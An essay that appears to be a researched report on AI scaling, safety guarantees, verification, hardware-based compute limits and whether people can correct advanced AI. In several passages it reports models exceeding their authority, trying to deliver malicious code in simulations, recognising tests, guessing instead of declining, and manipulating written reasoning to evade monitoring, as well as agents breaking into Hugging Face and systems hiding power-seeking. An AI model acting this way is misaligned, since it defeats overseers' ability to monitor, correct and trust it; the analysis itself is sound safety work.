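The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In Fortune (2025), he restated the argument that the measures that improved with scale had never captured genuine comprehension, and said he had always known the trend couldn't last. His forecast has done badly as a prediction of what AI would be able to do, but it looks much better as a prediction about pretraining alone, since developers have moved a large part of their computing to other stages of training.

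When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it also predicted that scaling up existing methods would not be enough to beat the test and that new ideas would be needed. Twenty months later, models reached 95.8%, and they were still large trained networks. Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as a new idea, and the companies keep many details of their methods secret.

Failed predictions of this sort don't show that there is no limit. A critic who names a specific task gives developers a target, and current training works best on tasks that are easy to score. Predictions are more informative when they concern abilities that a short test can't measure, such as running an original research programme or learning a job over several months.

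Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in a large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than in an earlier edition. Their forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. Because the answers to two questions that sound similar differ by 69 years, any single date from such a survey deserves little trust. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s.

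### The AAAI survey of March 2025

Critics of scaling often cite a survey in the AAAI panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey also found that 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, about a fifth worked in companies, and roughly half were in North America.

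The respondents were members of the research community who chose to answer, so the uncertainty in the 76% is unknown, but larger than the margin of about four percentage points that a random sample of that size would have. Academics may see the weaknesses of the dominant method more clearly than people who sell it, but they also have less access to the largest models, and many have spent their careers on alternatives.

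The question is ambiguous because "scaling" can mean ever larger pretraining runs or the whole approach, including tools and steady refinements. Respondents who read it differently could give the same answer for different reasons. When respondents answered, reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning was new, and METR's time horizon was about an hour when the report was published.

One common reason for doubt has since weakened. According to IBM's *Beyond big models*, the majority view is that AI must add structured reasoning and a deeper understanding of cause and effect. Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher and past AAAI president, is among those who question whether bigger models will be enough. Structured reasoning has improved enormously, mostly through further training of large networks and more thinking time, with help from proof checkers and other tools. Researchers who expected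 structured reasoning to need a different kind of system were probably wrong.

The majority could still be right about the outcome. No system yet learns continually on the job as people do, and Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected papers written by frontier agents. A respondent who thought in 2025 that these abilities would need a new method has not been proved wrong, but any who doubted that current methods could produce original mathematics were mistaken.

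## What the answer on scaling means for guarantees, and the reverse

A system has general capability only if what it learned in training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. A guarantee has to cover unfamiliar situations too, so both questions seem to depend on generalisation. Even so, a method might be general without anyone being able to guarantee its behaviour. If that were impossible, scaling would stop producing capability at about the point where it stopped producing predictable behaviour, which would be reassuring.

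### Whether one cause decides both questions

The premise has support inside the industry. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems work in settings less and less like their training. He adds that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. With a good theory, developers could also predict which abilities a training run will produce, so the lack of one affects both questions. Pachocki still expects capability to keep rising.

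The inference fails because a guarantee is a claim that somebody can check, and a system can behave well without anyone being able to prove that it will. People, for example, have general capability, but nobody has a guarantee of how any of them will behave. Guarantees can also exist without general capability. Engineers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which can only advise aircraft.

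Capability and guarantees also depend on different measurements. Capability is measured by how well a system usually does, or even by its best attempt, while a guarantee has to cover its worst. A system that proves a hard theorem once in 1,000 attempts is useful, because a proof checker can pick out the correct proof. But if a system controls a floodgate, opening it at the wrong moment even once in 1,000 attempts can flood a town.

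The argument partly holds for long tasks, because longer tasks require more reliable steps. To complete a task of 1,000 steps half the time, with no chance to fix mistakes, a system has to fail at fewer than 0.07% of the steps. But 0.07% is still about 700 times a limit of one in a million, and systems that notice and repair their own mistakes can fail more often and still finish. The calculation also counts only mistakes that spoil the task, so a system that harms a bystander but completes the task looks just as capable.

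### How often capable models guess

Test results from late 2026 show how far capability and reliability can separate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate", set out in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 177 incorrectly, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 123. Its rate is 177/300, or 59%, although it answered only 17.7% of all questions incorrectly. The measure shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

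The table shows this guessing rate next to the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The figures come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 (November) | 59% |
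| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 (November) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 (November) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 (September) | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 (September) | 4% |

Only scores from the same month are comparable, since GPT-6 Astra's score had risen to about 57 by November. Models with nearly the same score in the same month differ greatly in how often they guess.

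The factual questions are one of the nine tests in the index, so a model can raise its index score by guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, so Argon may be somewhat weaker than GPT-6 Astra at other things. The separation doesn't depend on this pair, because other models also show that knowing more does not make a model better at admitting what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly, or some 57% of the questions it didn't get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that share was only 8%.

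Incentives explain some of this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer. If wrong answers lose no points, a model maximises its score by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing improves the expected score only when p is above one half. Developers can change this behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest increase in accuracy. The rate also depends on thinking time. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

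OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. Rates of 2% and 51% can both be accurate if they come from different tests, so a customer can learn little from either without a description of the questions and the formula.

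A model's actions vary between tests in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs. The two tests measured different behaviour, and the model often identified the institute's simulation as fake, but the 0% result alone would have badly misled a reader.

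The figures show that scaling can make a model much more capable without making it reliable. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what its user wanted. None of the models measured is fully general, so the figures don't prove that a general system could be this unreliable.

### If scaling is enough

In this case, general systems arrive with whatever guarantees exist at the time, so the limit is how quickly researchers can improve those guarantees. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. If verifiers could handle networks ten times larger each year, they would need almost four years to close that gap. Even then, the proofs might cover only narrow properties, and frontier models would probably have grown.

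Scaling can also weaken the evidence that developers already have. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

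If scaling alone produces general capability, one advantage for control is that the resulting systems would be larger versions of those researchers already study, so today's verifiers, tests and monitoring tools would at least be designed for the right kind of system. Another is that training them would take a great deal of specialised hardware, which governments can find and count.

### If a new method is needed

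Developers would have more time in this case, but they wouldn't know what they had to certify. Some of the proposed methods, such as an explicit world model with a separate verifier, might be easier to certify than present networks.

Separate modules can also divide a proof into manageable parts. Suppose engineers prove that a car's vision module locates every obstacle to within half a metre, and that its planning module stays at least two metres from every location the vision module reports. The car then stays at least a metre and a half from every obstacle, and neither proof has to cover the whole system. This works only if the planner gets its information through the channel the proof describes. If the world model is itself a network with billions of weights, calling it a module doesn't make it easier to understand.

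Continual learning, which many critics of scaling consider essential, would make certification harder, because a certificate for one set of weights may not hold once they change. Suppose a proof shows that a network's safety score is 0.2 above the required minimum, and that moving the weights by a distance d lowers the score by at most 10 × d. The certificate then holds for any total change smaller than 0.02. If each update moves the weights by 0.0001, the certificate may no longer hold after 200 updates, which a system that learns from every conversation could make in minutes.

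Test results also go out of date as a model keeps learning. If a million users each teach their own copy of a model, there will soon be a million different networks. Showing that every one of them fails less than once in a million uses would take about three trillion trials without a failure, and the copies would keep learning during the tests. Developers could freeze the weights between certifications, but they would lose some of the benefit of continual learning.

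A gate like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose is more robust, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights. But a learner that keeps improving will get better at finding gaps in the specification.

### Preparing for either answer

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues that researchers should prepare for general systems that are not language models even if they doubt such systems will come first. He expects language models to plateau before they transform the world, but he isn't sure. Many alignment researchers who expect the opposite still give his scenario more than a 10% chance, and he thinks that is enough to justify working on it.

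Byrnes addresses his argument to Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher at DeepMind who hopes to discover how the brain's cortex learns. Byrnes agrees that this could lead to general AI, and for that reason wants researchers to solve the problem of motives first. In his account, drives such as hunger and the wish for friendship come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so researchers who found out how the cortex learns could build a powerful learner without knowing how to give it good motives. Such a design would have a separate module for motives, but engineers would still need to work out what to put in it.

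Byrnes also doubts that a new method would leave much time for certification. Few people pay attention to an algorithm until it works extremely well, and by then the chips, software and engineers needed to scale it up already exist. He thinks the gap between wide attention and serious danger could be a couple of years, or nothing. The extra time that the search for a new method provides may pass before anyone knows which method to certify.

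George expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes replies that the danger can grow without problems getting steadily worse, since a system that wants power has reason to behave well until it can win. That is a good objection to relying on early warnings alone, but it assumes that systems will want power and be skilled enough to hide it.

A different criticism, from a commenter on Byrnes's essay, is that nobody can yet rule out a combination of the two cases. A scaled-up language model might be clumsy and unsuited to many jobs, yet just good enough at research to develop a better architecture within a year or two. People would then need guarantees for the language model while it designed its successor, and different guarantees for the successor soon afterwards. Since no one can say which route development will take, there is a case for favouring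 work that helps on all of them, such as better specifications and independent verifiers, over work that depends on a guess about one architecture. Byrnes's own programme depends on such a guess, though he argues that people already know enough about the brain's algorithms to make progress.

### Limiting capability to what people can certify

If guarantees can't catch up, people could hold capability back. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments prohibit some AI development, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage the rest through strong institutions. He wants the prohibition defined as precisely as possible and enforced through computing hardware, because advanced AI chips are scarce and very hard to make, while software is easy to copy and carry across borders.

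The chips could enforce some of the rules themselves. A chip could stop working outside an approved location, or connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. A metered chip would perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until it received a new licence, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding that licence. Similar security features already protect mobile phones.

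The proposal to control AI through its hardware depends on the answer about scaling. Aguirre reasons that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful general AI, so controlling the hardware controls the AI. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI might run on a single gaming processor. If he is right, hardware controls would work reasonably well on language models but fail on the brain-like systems that replaced them.

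Even for present methods, a fixed limit on computation restricts less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimated that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, the same limit would after five years allow results that once took 243 times as much computation. At the newer estimate of sixfold, the factor is nearly 7,800. Other ways to define the limit have different weaknesses.

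| What the limit restricts | How an inspector checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Count chips and running time | Better algorithms get more from the same computation |
| Measured capability | Run tests | Scores change with the setup and thinking time |
| Systems without a certificate | Ask for the certificate | No frontier model has one that covers its general behaviour |
| Connections to the outside world | Inspect the network and permissions | A capable system may obtain access that nobody gave it |

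A strict rule of "no certificate, no use" would match what regulators demand of aircraft, but it would mean withdrawing the AI systems that more than a billion people use. A workable limit therefore has to accept evidence weaker than a guarantee, or apply the strict rule only where a failure could do the most damage. Pachocki points out that a system can be dangerous once it exceeds people at enough things, even if not at everything, and that people find it harder to tell how capable a system is as it overtakes them on more measures.

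He nonetheless called for limits in September 2026, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

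The response to such statements showed how hard it is to turn them into a limit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Both objections concern whether anyone would keep to a limit, and neither shows that one is unnecessary. A shared standard that outsiders can check would partly answer both, since it wouldn't rely on trusting a company or a rival government.

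Holding capability back also has drawbacks. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need capable and aligned AI to secure computers against hostile AI. How much a slowdown would weaken defenders depends on whether it also slows attackers. Pachocki also mentions scientific advances and new therapies, which a slowdown would delay. Opponents of a moratorium add that it would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weaker models, and that the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

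### Whether a guarantee is the right standard

Most safe technologies never had a guarantee covering everything they might do. If 3,000 patients take a new medicine in trials and none suffers a certain side effect, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Regulators approve medicines on evidence of this strength, then collect reports from doctors and withdraw any that prove harmful. Aviation combines calculations with backup systems and accident investigations. On this view, requiring a proof about AI sets a standard that would have prevented aeroplanes from flying.

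*Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes Nicholas Decker, who makes the argument by comparing AI to flying saucers. Nobody now works on keeping flying saucers from crashing, but if somebody invents them, engineers will test them and patch particular problems. He expects the same to happen with AI. The essay challenges him to imagine that he is the slave of demons who are mostly less intelligent than he is and far slower, and to consider whether testing and patching would make him safe for them. Unlike a flying saucer, Decker could work out what his inspectors want to see, and some models already recognise tests.

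The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, objects that this method works only if someone survives to make the corrections. Yudkowsky (2026), *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, takes its main examples from spaceflight and war. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander, so it could not send another update to correct the error.

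If each attempt at a design has a 10% chance of working, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Yudkowsky argues that people will have only one attempt with a superintelligence capable of killing them. They can experiment on weaker systems first, but those experiments are safe only because the systems are weak. He compares such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

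Yudkowsky's critics don't dispute that such a failure would be final. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and trial and error before then. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let people try some fixes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that people might catch systems trying to take over and learn from the attempts. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough.

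Yudkowsky isn't asking for a guarantee either. He denies that mathematics can prove AI safe, and says that every mathematical guarantee fails when conditions change. The second claim is right about statistical bounds but too strong for a proof that covers every input in a stated range. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier version of his case, he says he isn't claiming that alignment is impossible in principle, only that people are not on course to solve it in time.

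The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons carry over. Let t be the probability that methods which work on weaker systems also work on the first system that could prevent people from correcting it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people keep control 95% of the time if the methods carry over and 5% of the time if they don't. Then

chance of keeping control = 0.05 + 0.9 × t

MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. With these numbers, that estimate would require t below about 6%. Someone who trusts correction enough to expect a 90% chance of keeping control needs t above about 94%.

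To defend such a low t, MIRI needs a reason to think that almost nothing learned from weaker systems will hold at the decisive step, and that the step will come too suddenly for people to adjust. It isn't enough to show that a fatal failure is possible. A commenter on the statement by Bensinger and colleagues argued that three years of work with systems near human level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

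Those who rely on evidence have to show that the worst failures will appear first in systems too weak to make them permanent, and that people can still intervene if a fix turns out to be wrong. Developers could start to measure t by correcting a fault in one generation of models and checking how often the same method works on the next, using tests that those models don't recognise as tests. Even a long run of successes would not show whether the method works on the first system that can stop people from trying again.
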